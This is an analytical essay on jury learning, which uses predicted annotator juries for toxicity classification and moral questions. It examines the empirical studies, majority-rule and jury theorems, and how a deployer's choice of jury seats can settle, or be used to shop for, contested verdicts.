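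Thirteen of the 16 moderators mentioned diversity, equal representation or fairness as an aim, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments attacked. The form may also have encouraged this, because it listed seven racial categories, six of them non-White. A moderator who spread the seats evenly across the list would have made the jury 86% non-White.

The standard classifier was especially poor at predicting the ratings of the people moderators chose for their juries, with an average error of 1.05, compared with 0.62 for the jury learning model. When the team ran the moderators' juries on the test comments, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the standard classifier's. A comment counted as toxic if its score was at least 1, the rating for "slightly toxic". *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a later analysis of such studies, treats each jury rule as a different way of turning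 ratings into a measure of toxicity. On this view, a changed verdict means that the moderators changed whose idea of toxicity counted, not that the classifier made a factual mistake.

Gordon and colleagues attribute the changed verdicts to the juries' greater diversity, but their comparison varied both the people and the model. The jury learning model predicts ratings more accurately even for the original annotators, so an unknown share of the 13.6% of verdicts that changed would probably have changed even with a jury of the same composition as the annotator pool. Running the model with such a jury would separate the two effects.

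Verdicts changed more often on divisive comments. Pairs of annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time about comments whose verdict changed and 37.2% of the time about the rest. This fits the idea that jury composition matters most where people disagree. But divisive comments also tend to have average scores near the threshold, where almost any change to the model can reverse a verdict.

Sixteen people are too few to show what moderators in general would choose, and the participants never had to apply their juries to a real community or answer complaints about them. Their task was also to judge toxicity, meaning whether a comment would drive people out of a discussion. That question overlaps with moral judgment but is narrower than whether an act is wrong.

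Jury learning predicts how each annotator would answer alone, so the predicted jurors don't deliberate. Jurors in a court hear evidence and argue, and some change their minds. Hearing about strict safeguards might change a real juror's mind about assisted dying, but her predicted vote would stay the same. Leaving out discussion avoids the risk that a group will talk itself into a more extreme position, but it also makes the verdict closer to a poll than to a considered judgment.

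### Rebuilding the model on other data

The team hoped to deploy jury learning on platforms such as Reddit and Discord, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford AI researchers develop new algorithm for more inclusive content moderation* (2022). There seems to be no public report that either platform has adopted it. Later researchers have mostly tested the prediction model or used predicted answers for other purposes.

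Xu, Derricks and colleagues came closest to a replication in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025). They rebuilt the jury learning model with a newer text encoder and tested it on five datasets covering toxicity, offensiveness, politeness, the safety of chatbot conversations and how doctors talk to patients. They compared it with their own model, which sends each case to different specialised subnetworks depending partly on the annotator's demographic characteristics.

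The jury learning model was often among the second-best systems, but it did much worse on toxicity, where the data came from the same collection Gordon and colleagues had used. One likely reason is that only 40% of the annotators in the toxicity data overlapped between training and testing, compared with 85 to 92% in the other datasets. The model has no learned embedding for a new annotator, so it loses the information that had helped it most. When Xu and colleagues averaged the predictions for each comment, the leading models performed about equally well on toxicity. The original result may therefore depend on having training labels from the jurors, which is a problem for a deployer who wants to include people who have labelled nothing.

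Jury learning needs a model that predicts each annotator's ratings, but it doesn't have to be a Deep and Cross Network, and seats can be allotted the same way with another model. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024) compared several ways of predicting individual ratings. The most accurate fed embeddings of the comment and of information about the annotator into a fairly simple network. It did better than putting the same kinds of information in a language model's prompt.

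### Predicted jurors who call in real ones

*Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) uses predicted answers to decide when several people should review a case. In many online communities, a single volunteer decides whether to remove a post, even though another might have decided differently. The system predicts how each member of a moderation team would rule. If it predicts disagreement, it recommends a panel, and the moderators themselves vote.

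The first test of the idea was a simulation on the same toxicity comments, this time counting only ratings of "moderately toxic" or higher as toxic. The model predicted 82% of individual ratings correctly, while always answering "not toxic" would have been right 71% of the time. The system compared one person's decision on each comment with the share of 100 other annotators predicted to call it toxic, and prioritized the comments with the largest gap for review. A second person then judged each selected comment, and a third broke any tie. Sending about a third of the comments to these panels made decisions nearly as consistent with the annotators' majority as sending all of them.

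The second test was closer to real moderation. Paid crowdworkers applied a rule from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The model had far less training data, and the system had to send 60% of cases to panels to get a similar benefit. The system still did better than choosing cases at random.

Koshy and colleagues measured success by agreement with the majority, so consistency here does not mean that minorities had more influence. Their system also guarantees no group a seat, because any moderator may join a panel. Its advantage over jury learning is that a wrong prediction does less harm. A case may miss a review it needed or get one it didn't, but the prediction is never counted as a moderator's vote.

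### Juries on moral questions

The annotator models that Ren and colleagues and Henderson and colleagues built for moral data could supply a jury's predictions. *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (2022) earlier modelled individual commenters on Reddit's moral dilemmas. These studies cover only the first half of jury learning, predicting individual answers.

Ren and colleagues also point to a possible alternative to demographic seats. They noticed types of annotator in their results, such as those who mark moral concerns often and those who mark them sparingly, and a deployer could allot seats to types like these. But a jury balanced this way might balance only labelling habits.

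*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) extends the jury from labels to anything a system might output. It defines a test in which each juror *j* has a score for response *y* to prompt *x*, and a chosen function *w* combines the scores:

*w*(*j*₁(*x*, *y*), …, *j*ₙ(*x*, *y*))

Taking the mean is one choice of *w*. A developer can then train a system to produce responses with a high combined score.

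Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, applied a similar idea to moral questions. In her system, a language model proposes several answers, and a jury of personal models votes on which one to give. Each simulated juror has six weights for how much the juror values care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Each answer has a rating for how far it upholds or rejects each value. To score an answer, the juror multiplies each weight by the matching rating and adds the products, then ranks the answers by score.

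One answer to the question whether the law should punish blasphemy, for example, is that blasphemy defiles the whole country and deserves severe punishment. Its ratings are −1 for care, +1 for proportionality, +1 for authority, +2 for purity and 0 for the other two. A typical traditionalist from Freedman's simulated 16th century gives these four values weights of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.2, so the answer scores

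−0.5 + 0.8 + 1.2 + 2.4 = 3.9

A typical progressive from the simulated 21st century has weights of 1.2, 0.2, −0.4 and −0.6, and the same answer scores −2.6.

Freedman simulated juries of 30 from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries and had them vote on questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. On gender equality, each century's jury preferred a different answer under all four voting rules she used. On witchcraft, the 16th- and 20th-century juries preferred the same answer. When a jury drew equally on all three centuries, the winning answer depended on the voting rule for two of the three questions.

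These results show how a jury could settle moral questions, but they aren't evidence of real people's views. Freedman set the typical weights for each century by hand, so the disagreement between centuries follows largely from her assumptions. There seems to be no published test in which a deployer composes juries from real people's moral judgments and compares the predicted verdicts with those people's actual answers.

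Any stored jury can become outdated, because people's values change after they give their labels. Freedman therefore also proposes recruiting new annotators at regular intervals and dropping the oldest. Adding a person takes little data, because the system has to learn only that person's six weights. In the simulation, 20 comparisons between answers per person were enough to reproduce 86 to 91% of that person's preferences between pairs of new answers.

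She proves that the distance between the jury's values and the current population's is at most the sum of three errors. One comes from estimating each juror's weights, one from having a limited number of jurors, and one from out-of-date jurors. If values shift by at most *δ* per interval and the jury includes people from the last *ω* intervals, the third error is at most

(*ω* − 1)*δ* / 2

Keeping each year's recruits for five years instead of one makes the jury five times as large but lets its values lag behind the population's by up to 2*δ*. The proof assumes that recruits are a random sample of the population and that the same six values continue to describe what people care about. If people develop a moral concern that the six values don't capture, new jurors will hold it but their predicted votes will not reflect it.

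## Whether a jury escapes majority rule

Gordon and colleagues object to unexamined majority rule and offer developers control over how a majority forms. They do not claim that jury learning does away with majorities. Whether it escapes majority rule depends on how that term is defined.

### Three meanings of majority rule

People use the phrase for three different things:

- Equal counting: everyone in the pool has the same weight.
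- Largest-group rule: the view that prevails in the largest group decides.
- More-than-half rule: an answer wins if more than half of the votes support it.

In the invented pool, all twelve votes counted equally, and the answer that won by 7 to 5 was also the one most of the non-religious annotators preferred. But if the eight non-religious annotators had split 5 to 3 for "acceptable" and all four religious annotators had answered "wrong", then "wrong" would have won by 7 to 5. The largest group's preferred answer would have lost, even with equal counting and the more-than-half rule.

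| Method | Equal counting | Largest group's view wins | More than half decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Soft label, likeliest answer used | Yes, unless weighted | Usually | Yes |
| Soft label, answer drawn by lot | Yes, unless weighted | In proportion to its support | No |
| Annotator models, all averaged | Yes | Usually | Usually |
| Jury that votes on categories | Only if seats match the pool | Depends on the seats | Yes |
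| Jury that averages ratings | Only if seats match the pool | Depends on the seats | No |

A deployer who gives religious annotators eight of the twelve jury seats no longer counts annotators equally and overrules the largest group. But the jury still reaches its verdict of "wrong" by a 7 to 5 vote, so a majority still decides, now within a jury whose makeup the deployer chose.

Juries that average ratings don't always follow the majority, because the mean also reflects how strongly jurors feel. In the toxicity experiments, a comment counted as toxic if the jury's mean rating was at least 1 on a scale from 0 to 4. Three jurors who rate a comment 4 can therefore outweigh nine who rate it 0, since the mean is exactly 1. If seven jurors rate a comment 1 and five rate it 0, the mean is 0.58 and the comment does not count as toxic, although most of the jury found it slightly toxic. Such extreme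 cases are probably rare, because a model that minimises squared error seldom predicts extreme ratings.

The system then takes the median of 100 sampled juries, which for yes-or-no questions amounts to a second majority vote, this time among juries. With four religious seats, a single jury would have about a 16% chance of voting "wrong" on assisted dying, but that verdict has almost no chance of winning across 100 juries. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that this step ignores outlying juries.

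### How averaging brings the majority back

An annotator model can predict dissent correctly and still have no effect on the verdict if the developer averages all the models' predictions at the end. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) tested this kind of system on HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 online posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 48.7% of the posts in the training set.

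The team trained three BERT-based classifiers: one on majority labels, one on soft labels, and one with a separate head for each of the 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts. For the third, the team averaged the heads' probabilities to get a single answer.

| Result on test posts | Hard labels | Soft labels | Separate heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unanimous posts | 0.801 | 0.802 | 0.826 |
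| Accuracy, disputed posts | 0.579 | 0.577 | 0.545 |
| Accuracy, disputed posts with the label "offensive" | 0.454 | 0.462 | 0.245 |
| Share of answers on disputed posts that match a dissenter | 0.291 | 0.308 | 0.307 |
| Average confidence in wrong answers, hate-or-offensive posts | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

Accuracy here means agreement with the majority label, so a model that always gave the dissenter's answer would score zero on the disputed posts. The share of answers that match a dissenter is more informative, and it varied little between models.

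Muhumuza and colleagues say that roughly 70% of predictions on disputed posts match the majority, but that figure seems to include predictions that matched none of the three annotators. For the hard-label model, 58% of predictions matched the majority, 29% matched a dissenter, and 13% matched nobody. That model never saw a dissenting label in training, so its matches with dissenters are mistakes about the majority's view. They aren't evidence of fair representation, even though 29% is close to the third of the votes that a lone dissenter holds among three annotators. The other two models did little better.

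Separate heads did make the model less confident in its wrong answers. On posts where annotators disagreed only about whether the post was hate speech or offensive, it gave those answers an average probability of 0.495, compared with 0.710 for the hard-label model. Lower confidence could help a platform choose posts for human review if the model remains more confident when it is right, but averaging many heads that disagree tends to lower confidence in correct answers too.

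These hate-or-offensive posts made up 42.6% of the 950 disputed test posts, and Muhumuza and colleagues argue that disagreement concentrates at this boundary. The boundary is an important source of disagreement, but the other 57.4% of disputed posts had at least one vote for "normal", so more of the disputes were about whether a post was harmful at all.

The annotators also highlighted the words that led them to their labels, which gives some evidence about why they disagreed. The team measured the overlap between two annotators by dividing the number of words both highlighted by the number at least one highlighted. Among pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hate speech or offensive, 58.2% had an overlap above 0.5, and some highlighted exactly the same words. Average overlap was about the same for pairs who chose different labels (0.586) as for pairs who chose the same one (0.568).

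This suggests that annotators saw the same evidence but set different thresholds for hate. Misreading is still possible, since two people can highlight the same slur while only one notices that the writer is quoting someone else. The team agrees that three labels per post are too few to distinguish different thresholds from error.

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that developers have to change how they collect labels, such as by replacing the categories with a 1-to-5 scale of harm. Their results support a narrower claim, because every system they tested merged all the answers in the end. They note that averaging the heads can erase minority views that individual heads have learned. A jury could use the same heads and count them differently, but they did not test jury learning, which needs information about annotators that HateXplain lacks.

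### Changing the rule instead of the seats

A deployer can also change the verdict by changing the aggregation rule while keeping the same jury. The table uses the large pool from the seat calculation, in which 75% of religious annotators and 25% of the others would condemn assisted dying.

| Aggregation rule | Non-religious and religious seats | Support for "wrong" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half, in the pool's proportions | 8 and 4 | 5 of 12 votes | Acceptable |
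| More than half, with equal seats | 6 and 6 | 6 of 12 votes | Tie |
| Two-thirds needed to condemn | 8 and 4 | 5 of 12 votes | Acceptable |
| Two-thirds needed to accept | 8 and 4 | 5 of 12 votes | Wrong |
| Either group's majority can condemn | Any | One group of two | Wrong |
| Both groups' majorities needed to condemn | Any | One group of two | Acceptable |

If the jury matches the pool's proportions, neither side has the eight votes needed for a two-thirds majority, so the verdict depends on which answer the deployer treats as the default. To get a jury that condemns assisted dying, the deployer would need seven religious seats under a simple majority rule. A two-thirds rule would require ten, which would give an expected eight votes. With nine, about half of the sampled juries would reach eight votes.

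When each group votes separately, the outcome depends on which groups are included, not on how many seats each one has, as long as each has enough jurors to show what most of its members think. If any group's majority can condemn an act, adding doctors or disabled people as a group gives one more group that power.

Requiring both groups to agree resembles a legislature with two chambers, which Gordon and colleagues mention as a common protection for minorities. But this requirement protects only people who are content with the default. Here it would stop religious annotators from condemning assisted dying, even though they are the smaller group. A deployer who wants to protect a minority therefore has to know which outcome would harm it. On a comment filter, for example, a veto over removal helps people whose speech others want to suppress, but targets of abuse need a veto over publication.

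### What singles out simple majority

The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, simple majority is the only aggregation rule that meets four conditions. The philosopher Christian List, in *Social Choice Theory*, states them for a group in which everybody votes for one option or the other, and the result may be a tie:

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
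- Anonymity: the result stays the same if people swap votes with one another.
- Neutrality: if everyone switches to the other option, the result switches too.
- Positive responsiveness: if some people switch to an option and nobody else changes, that option still wins if it was winning before, and it now wins if there was a tie.

By the theorem, anyone who prefers another rule to simple majority must give up at least one of the four conditions. This does not show that simple majority is fair, because a fair rule might not need all four.

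Requiring two-thirds to condemn violates neutrality. List notes that this can be reasonable when one side is favoured by default, as innocence is in court. A platform might likewise presume that a comment should stay up. Requiring two-thirds for either verdict, and sending everything else to a moderator, violates positive responsiveness, because one extra vote does not break a 6 to 6 tie. The rules that count each group's majority separately violate both neutrality and anonymity.

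Whether jury learning meets the conditions depends on who counts as a voter. A simple majority among the twelve jurors meets all four. But across the whole pool, a jury whose seats don't match the pool's proportions violates anonymity. In the original pool of twelve, giving religious annotators eight of the twelve seats has the same effect as giving each of the four religious annotators two votes and each of the eight others half a vote:

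votes for "wrong" = 3 × 2 + 2 × 0.5 = 7

votes for "acceptable" = 1 × 2 + 6 × 0.5 = 5

Jury learning is therefore a weighted majority rule in which the deployer sets the weights. A critic could object that it is unfair for a religious annotator's vote to count four times as much as anyone else's.

That objection would be powerful in an election, because citizens have an equal claim to a say in their own laws, but it is weaker for an annotator pool. The pool consists of whoever accepted the work, so counting each annotator equally does not treat the people affected by the verdict as equals.

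There can also be good reasons for unequal weights. List describes the Rae–Taylor theorem, which shows that majority rule gives each person the highest expected benefit if everyone is equally likely to prefer either option and gains one unit from getting their way and nothing otherwise. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey (2010) dropped the assumption of equal stakes and showed that total benefit is highest when each vote's weight is proportional to what the voter stands to gain or lose. By this standard, a religious annotator should have four times the weight only if she has four times as much at stake. That is hard to believe about assisted dying, where a terminally ill patient has far more at stake than an annotator with religious objections.

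### Minorities that always lose

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* entry distinguishes the problem of permanent minorities from the tyranny of the majority. A majority may sincerely try to treat a minority well, but the two may never agree on what good treatment is. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that a group that never gets its way is publicly treated as inferior, and that this weakens the majority's authority over it.

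Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, gives the example of nine people, five of whom always vote together. The other four may sometimes get what they want by luck, but their votes never affect a result. *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021) makes the related criticism that the usual defence of majority rule overlooks the power people gain from belonging to a larger group.

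Saunders concludes that political equality does not require majority rule, because drawing one vote at random also gives everyone an equal chance of deciding. In his example, three-quarters of a society always prefer the cheaper option and one-quarter always prefer the more beautiful one. Over four decisions, the smaller group would win none under majority rule. On average, it would win one if a vote were drawn at random and two, which is more than its share, if a coin were tossed.

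Majority rule is easier to defend where people who lose on one question often win on the next. In a legislature, a small group can also trade its support on one bill for help with another. Predicted jurors can't bargain, because the model predicts each person's answer to each text separately. A minority on a predicted jury can therefore influence the verdict only through the seats it holds.

Extra seats can help a minority if its members share a characteristic that the dataset records. But a fixed jury that gives religious annotators eight seats creates a new permanent minority, because non-religious annotators would then lose every question that splits the two groups the way assisted dying does. Juries that vary by topic could spread the wins more evenly.

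Changing how seats are divided between groups doesn't help people whose view is rare in every group. Suppose 10% of religious and 10% of non-religious annotators think eating meat is wrong. A jury of twelve will average 1.2 votes for that view, however the deployer divides the seats between the two groups. To give that view more influence, the deployer would have to pick jurors for their opinions, give the minority a veto or use a lottery. Picking jurors by opinion is less reliable for these people, because annotator models tend to predict unusual annotators poorly.

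Some minorities ought to lose every time, so helping permanent minorities also requires a minimum moral standard. Saunders gives the Ku Klux Klan as an example and says it should be excluded because its policies are unjust, not because few people support them.

### Whether a majority is likely to be right

Another defence of majority rule is that majorities tend to find the right answer. It rests on the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem covers choices between two options, one of which is correct whatever the voters think, and in List's version it has two further conditions:

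- Competence: every voter has the same probability of choosing the correct option, this probability is above one half, and it is the same whichever option is correct.
- Independence: once the correct option is fixed, how one person votes has no bearing on how likely anyone else is to vote either way.

If voters are also fallible and vote for what they believe, a majority of three or more voters, in odd numbers to avoid ties, is more likely to be right than any one of them. The majority's probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. With 10,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 97.7% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 99.97%, which is too high. If each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority becomes more likely to be wrong as the group grows. Adding more of Calhoun's supporters to a jury on slavery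 would have made a correct verdict less likely.

Philosophers dispute whether moral questions have correct answers of this kind. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* calls the existence of a correct option the theorem's main metaphysical assumption. Some critics object that political choices concern values or preferences, so voters have no truth to find. Dietrich and Spiekermann think this depends partly on the question. People asked what they prefer report on themselves, whereas people asked what is better seem to make a judgment that could be mistaken. Whether that judgment really could be mistaken depends on one's view of ethics.

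The theorem would not settle the assisted-dying example even if there were a correct answer. If "wrong" is correct, non-religious annotators have only a 25% chance of being right, and if "acceptable" is correct, religious annotators have the same chance. Either way, one group fails the competence condition on this question, so the theorem can't support a verdict by a jury drawn from both groups or show which group a deployer should trust.

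Independence is also doubtful. People who attend the same church or read the same newspapers hear the same arguments, and a misleading argument can mislead many of them at once. Dietrich and Spiekermann explain that holding these shared influences fixed makes independence plausible but competence implausible, because on some questions the shared evidence misleads most people. Predicted votes are even less independent, because one model produces them all and they share its errors.

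Dietrich and Spiekermann offer a more cautious theorem. It assumes that votes are independent once the problem and its shared influences are fixed. All voters must have the same chance of being right on a given problem, but that chance can vary from problem to problem. The chance must be at least as likely to exceed one half by any given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount. Larger groups then do at least as well as smaller ones, but their reliability approaches a limit below 1 unless voters are competent on every problem. The theorem still assumes that there is a correct answer and that people tend to find it.

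Voters may also differ in how often they are right. List notes that, if these rates are known and the votes are independent, the best rule weights each voter in proportion to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that the voter is right. Someone who is right 75% of the time should have about 2.7 times the weight of someone right 60% of the time. This could justify extra seats for people who recognise coded insults, because researchers can check what a phrase means to those who use it. But nobody can measure *p* for the moral question itself without first knowing the right answers.

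Larger juries are well suited to finding out what most people in a chosen population think. Dietrich and Spiekermann discuss a view on which the correct option is the one the majority really prefers. Drawing more jurors can make an estimate of that preference more accurate, if the model predicts their judgments well. But this only supports using a jury as an opinion poll, and the majority's view may still be morally wrong.

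### When a single verdict is avoidable

One objection to all these alternatives is that they still override someone. If twelve people disagree about whether to remove a comment, either verdict goes against some of them. Gordon and colleagues accept this, and they are right that no classifier can please every user. But rules such as simple majority and a lottery differ in how many people they override and in whether the same people lose each time.

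A single verdict is also not always necessary. A platform can hide a comment from readers who would find it offensive and show it to everyone else. Fleisig and colleagues warn that such personalisation only changes the moral question, because someone has to decide when it is appropriate. For instance, personalisation might show people misinformation they already believe. It also fails when a comment harms someone other than the reader. If someone posts a woman's home address and urges people to attack her, hiding the post from her does not protect her, so the platform has to decide whether to remove it for everyone.

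Systems that can do more than answer yes or no can sometimes satisfy both sides. Fleisig and colleagues describe two annotators who prefer different replies from a language model. One wants a reply that does not discriminate, and the other wants a short one. A short reply that does not discriminate would suit them both. Similarly, a platform can put a warning on a disputed comment instead of removing it or leaving it untouched.

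A system asked about assisted dying could set out the main arguments on each side, and many supporters and opponents might accept that as a fair answer. A hospital that has received a patient's request for help to die cannot do the same, because it must either help her or refuse. A balanced answer is also not always neutral. Someone has to decide which questions should get one, and a system that set out the case for and against slavery as though both had merit would be taking a bad moral position.

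## Who holds moral authority when a deployer configures the jury

A deployer who configures a jury casts no vote on assisted dying, but decides how much everyone else's vote counts. That suggests an argument against jury learning:

1. On contested items, the jury composition settles the verdict.
2. The deployer sets the jury composition.
3. Whoever settles the verdict on a moral question exercises moral authority over it.
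4. So jury learning gives the deployer moral authority over contested items.

### When the seats settle a verdict

When moderators chose the juries in Gordon and colleagues' experiment, only about one verdict in seven changed. But changes were more common for comments that annotators disagreed about, which are the kind of item the first premise concerns.

When a jury is built from groups, its expected support for "wrong" is the average of the groups' support, weighted by their seats, so it lies between the lowest group's support and the highest's. The deployer can therefore get either verdict if at least one group is above one half and another is below it, but only one verdict if all the groups are on the same side. On assisted dying, the religious and non-religious annotators are on opposite sides, so the allocation of seats determines the verdict.

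Assigning seats to particular annotators mostly removes this limit. Gordon and colleagues' pool had 17,280 people, so a view that only 1% held would have about 173 supporters, far more than enough to fill a jury of twelve.

The deployer depends on decisions that other people have made. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) argues that society has no single combined moral view for an AI system's designers to discover, because the result of combining people's views depends on three decisions. The table applies these decisions to jury learning.

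| Decision | What it covers | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing: whose views count | The pool | The dataset's creators |
| | The seats | The deployer |
| Measurement: how to find out people's views | The question and the recorded characteristics | The dataset's creators |
| | The annotator model | The model's developer |
| Aggregation: how to combine the views | Mean or vote, and the threshold | The deployer |

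How people's views are measured can be enough to reverse a result. Baum gives the example of an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that copies her habits will speed, while one that follows her views on how she should drive will save energy. Similarly, someone may consider assisted dying wrong but think the law should permit it, so the verdict can depend on which question the dataset's creators asked. If they never asked annotators about their religion, a deployer could not allot jury seats by religion. The first premise is therefore true of many contested items, but only once the pool, the question, the model and the aggregation rule are fixed.

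### Two deployers with the same data

Suppose a Catholic hospital network and a secular patients' charity each build a service that answers moral questions about medical care, using the same large annotator pool and the same annotator model. The hospital network gives eight of the twelve jury seats to religious annotators because most of its patients are believers. The charity follows the pool's proportions and gives them four. On assisted dying, the expected vote is 7 to 5 for "wrong" on the network's jury and 7 to 5 for "acceptable" on the charity's.

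Both organisations can truthfully tell users that most of a predicted jury supported the verdict. But neither can say that the annotators' opinions alone produced it, because both used the same opinions and differed only in how they allocated the jury seats.

Neither organisation has necessarily done anything wrong. A patient who chose a Catholic hospital for its moral teaching has a reason to accept its jury, and the charity's members may have a similar reason to accept theirs. But if a national health service adopted one of the two systems and patients had nowhere else to go, the jury would affect people who had never agreed to the reasons for its composition. A deployer's standing to settle a moral question depends partly on its relationship with the people affected, which the labels don't record.

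### What the deployer can hand over

Gordon and colleagues hold that practitioners are responsible for deciding explicitly whose voices a classifier reflects, but they do not insist that practitioners decide alone. In their example, the founder of a news-sharing site first chooses a jury herself, then invites members to test different juries and agree on one. The deployer therefore chooses the jury by default, but several procedures can take that choice away from the deployer.

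A deployer that lets others choose the jurors still has considerable power. Gordon and colleagues leave open which comments should go to a jury, when a new jury is needed, and how to weigh its verdict against a human moderator's opinion. A platform could let its users pick every juror and then send the jury only trivial cases, or overrule it at will. A deployer can also take back a power it gave up voluntarily. It is therefore more accurate to say that the deployer either sets the jury's composition or decides who does, unless a law or contract prevents it.

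### Power, legitimacy and moral insight

The third premise wrongly assumes that anyone who settles a moral question has authority over it. A clerk who secretly alters a patient's records may gain power over her treatment without any legitimate right to it. Legitimacy doesn't guarantee moral insight either, since a judge with every right to decide a case can still decide it badly. And a patient's friend may see clearly what ought to happen but have no say in it.

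The first two premises show only that the deployer has power. If moral authority means the standing to settle a question, the conclusion doesn't follow. It follows instead that the deployer's power needs a justification from somewhere else, such as users' consent, a public mandate or a fair procedure.

Even a good justification of that kind would not make the verdicts right. Kazeev and Phan point out that a legitimate process can produce bad norms, since majorities have often endorsed discriminatory ones. *Justice After Identity* (2026) treats human preferences as evidence about how an AI system should behave, but not as the final standard. A system that resists a widespread prejudice may behave well even if it represents public opinion poorly.

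Baum argues that people who hope a large group will supply the missing insight need a standard for what counts as a better answer. They cannot take that standard from the group's own views, because the group would then be judged by its own opinions.

Deployers may therefore give someone a seat on the jury because that person is likely to judge the question well, or because that person is entitled to a say. Palliative-care doctors might qualify for a jury on assisted dying for the first reason, and terminally ill patients for either. Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, draw a related distinction between moral aggregation, which deals with competing values and uncertainty, and social aggregation, which deals with disagreement between people. A jury is a form of social aggregation, and it can reach a decision despite disagreement without establishing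 who is right.

### Choosing jurors with and without knowing their verdicts

Whether choosing a jury amounts to deciding its verdict depends on what the chooser knows about the jurors and why he chooses them. A court official who draws jurors at random affects the outcome of every trial, but she doesn't decide it because she can't tell how anyone will vote. If a prosecutor could read people's minds and seated only those who would convict, he would in effect be deciding the case himself.

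Deployers can usually predict some of a jury's verdicts but not all of them. A platform that uses one jury for 10,000 comments can't foresee most of the verdicts, but a deployer who writes a special rule giving religious jurors eight seats for comments on assisted dying knows fairly well how that jury will decide.

A deployer can foresee a jury's verdict without having chosen the jurors to get it. A platform might give Black annotators extra seats for comments about race because they are more likely to recognise coded insults, and expect to remove more comments as a result. One way to check whether the platform chose them for their knowledge or for their verdicts is to ask whether it would keep those seats if the same annotators turned out to be more tolerant than everyone else.

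### Shopping for a verdict

A deployer that has already decided assisted dying is wrong, and wants a jury that agrees, can try one jury after another. There are 18,564 ways to divide twelve seats among the seven racial categories on the moderators' form.

Counterfactual juries make even this search unnecessary. Gordon and colleagues intended them to help a community understand how much a verdict depended on the jury, but a deployer can run the same calculation before announcing a verdict. On assisted dying, giving three more seats to religious annotators is enough to change the verdict. The new jury will probably look reasonable, because the calculation keeps it as close as possible to the old one. With seven religious seats the median jury is sometimes tied, but the deployer can draw another 100 juries and report whichever run gives the answer it wants.

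*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) describes several ways designers can rig such a system. They can count only their allies, ask loaded questions or group people so that the favored side wins, as politicians do when they redraw electoral districts. They can also list all the ethically defensible designs and pick the one most likely to give the result they prefer, which is harder to detect. In the assisted-dying example, four religious seats would match the pool, six would treat the two groups equally, and eight would reflect the special importance of the question to believers. Each number is defensible, so a deployer can choose the one that gives the verdict they want and then cite the reason that supports it. Baum compares dishonest uses of such systems to the sham elections that authoritarian governments hold to appear legitimate.

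Verdict shopping also stops the jurors' opinions from affecting the verdict, unless no available jury would give the one the deployer wants. Suppose new evidence about safeguards softens people's views, so that only 55% of religious annotators and 20% of the others would still answer "wrong". An honest deployer who had settled on eight religious seats would now expect 5.2 votes for "wrong" (8 × 0.55 + 4 × 0.2), and the verdict would change to "acceptable". A verdict shopper would increase the religious seats to eleven, expect 6.25 votes, and keep the verdict it wanted. In this case, the deployer has taken over the decision, and the jury makes it look like the annotators' own.

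Outsiders can't recognise verdict shopping from the jury alone, because an honest deployer might have chosen the same seats. They would need to know whether the deployer chose the jury before or after seeing its verdicts. Deployers could make verdict shopping harder by publishing the composition, the aggregation rule and the method of drawing jurors before running the system, and by keeping a record of every jury they tested.

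Searching for a suitable jury is not always dishonest. The founder in Gordon and colleagues' example tries different juries and finds that one makes decisions that seem more sensible to her and her members. People often test moral principles similarly, by checking whether they give acceptable answers in familiar cases. To avoid simply building her own opinions into the system, she could choose the jury using one set of comments and then accept its verdicts on others, including verdicts she dislikes.

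### The case for an explicit choice

Gordon and colleagues defend jury learning mainly by arguing that ordinary classifiers already involve a choice of jury, which majority labels hide. They describe jury learning as a kind of procedural justice, which concerns the fairness of the process and does not guarantee fair outcomes. They want deployers to publish their jury compositions and offer a public interface where anyone can try other juries. An activist whose posts keep disappearing could then check whether the jury was full of her political opponents.

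Fleisig and colleagues also want developers to replace implicit moral decisions with explicit ones. They describe a range of labelling practices from "democratic" to "expert-driven". A task that requires medical knowledge needs trained annotators, while a community's rules should reflect all its members' views. Majority voting is one position in this range, even when a developer adopts it out of habit. If the developer states the choice openly, others can define and challenge it more easily.

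Dunivin, Han and Bollenbocher (2026), in *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation*, go further and argue that developers cannot avoid a moral commitment when designing how chatbots take people's social identity into account. Developers have to decide which failures to prevent, but libertarians and egalitarians, for example, disagree about what counts as harm and which trade-offs are legitimate. Dunivin and colleagues conclude that developers must choose a moral position and make the resulting system open to inspection and challenge. Using a jury would not avoid this choice, because a deployer who gave both camps seats would still have to decide how many each camp gets and what happens when they disagree.

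These arguments refute the idea that majority labels are neutral. Someone has to choose whose judgments count, but it doesn't follow that the deployer should be the one to choose.

Jury learning also gives the deployer more control over the result. A developer who downloads a dataset labeled by a skewed pool of annotators may have little idea which verdicts it will produce. With jury learning, the deployer can see the predicted effects of each jury composition and adjust the jury accordingly. This makes the choice of jury easier to inspect, but it also makes it easier to select a jury that will give a particular verdict.

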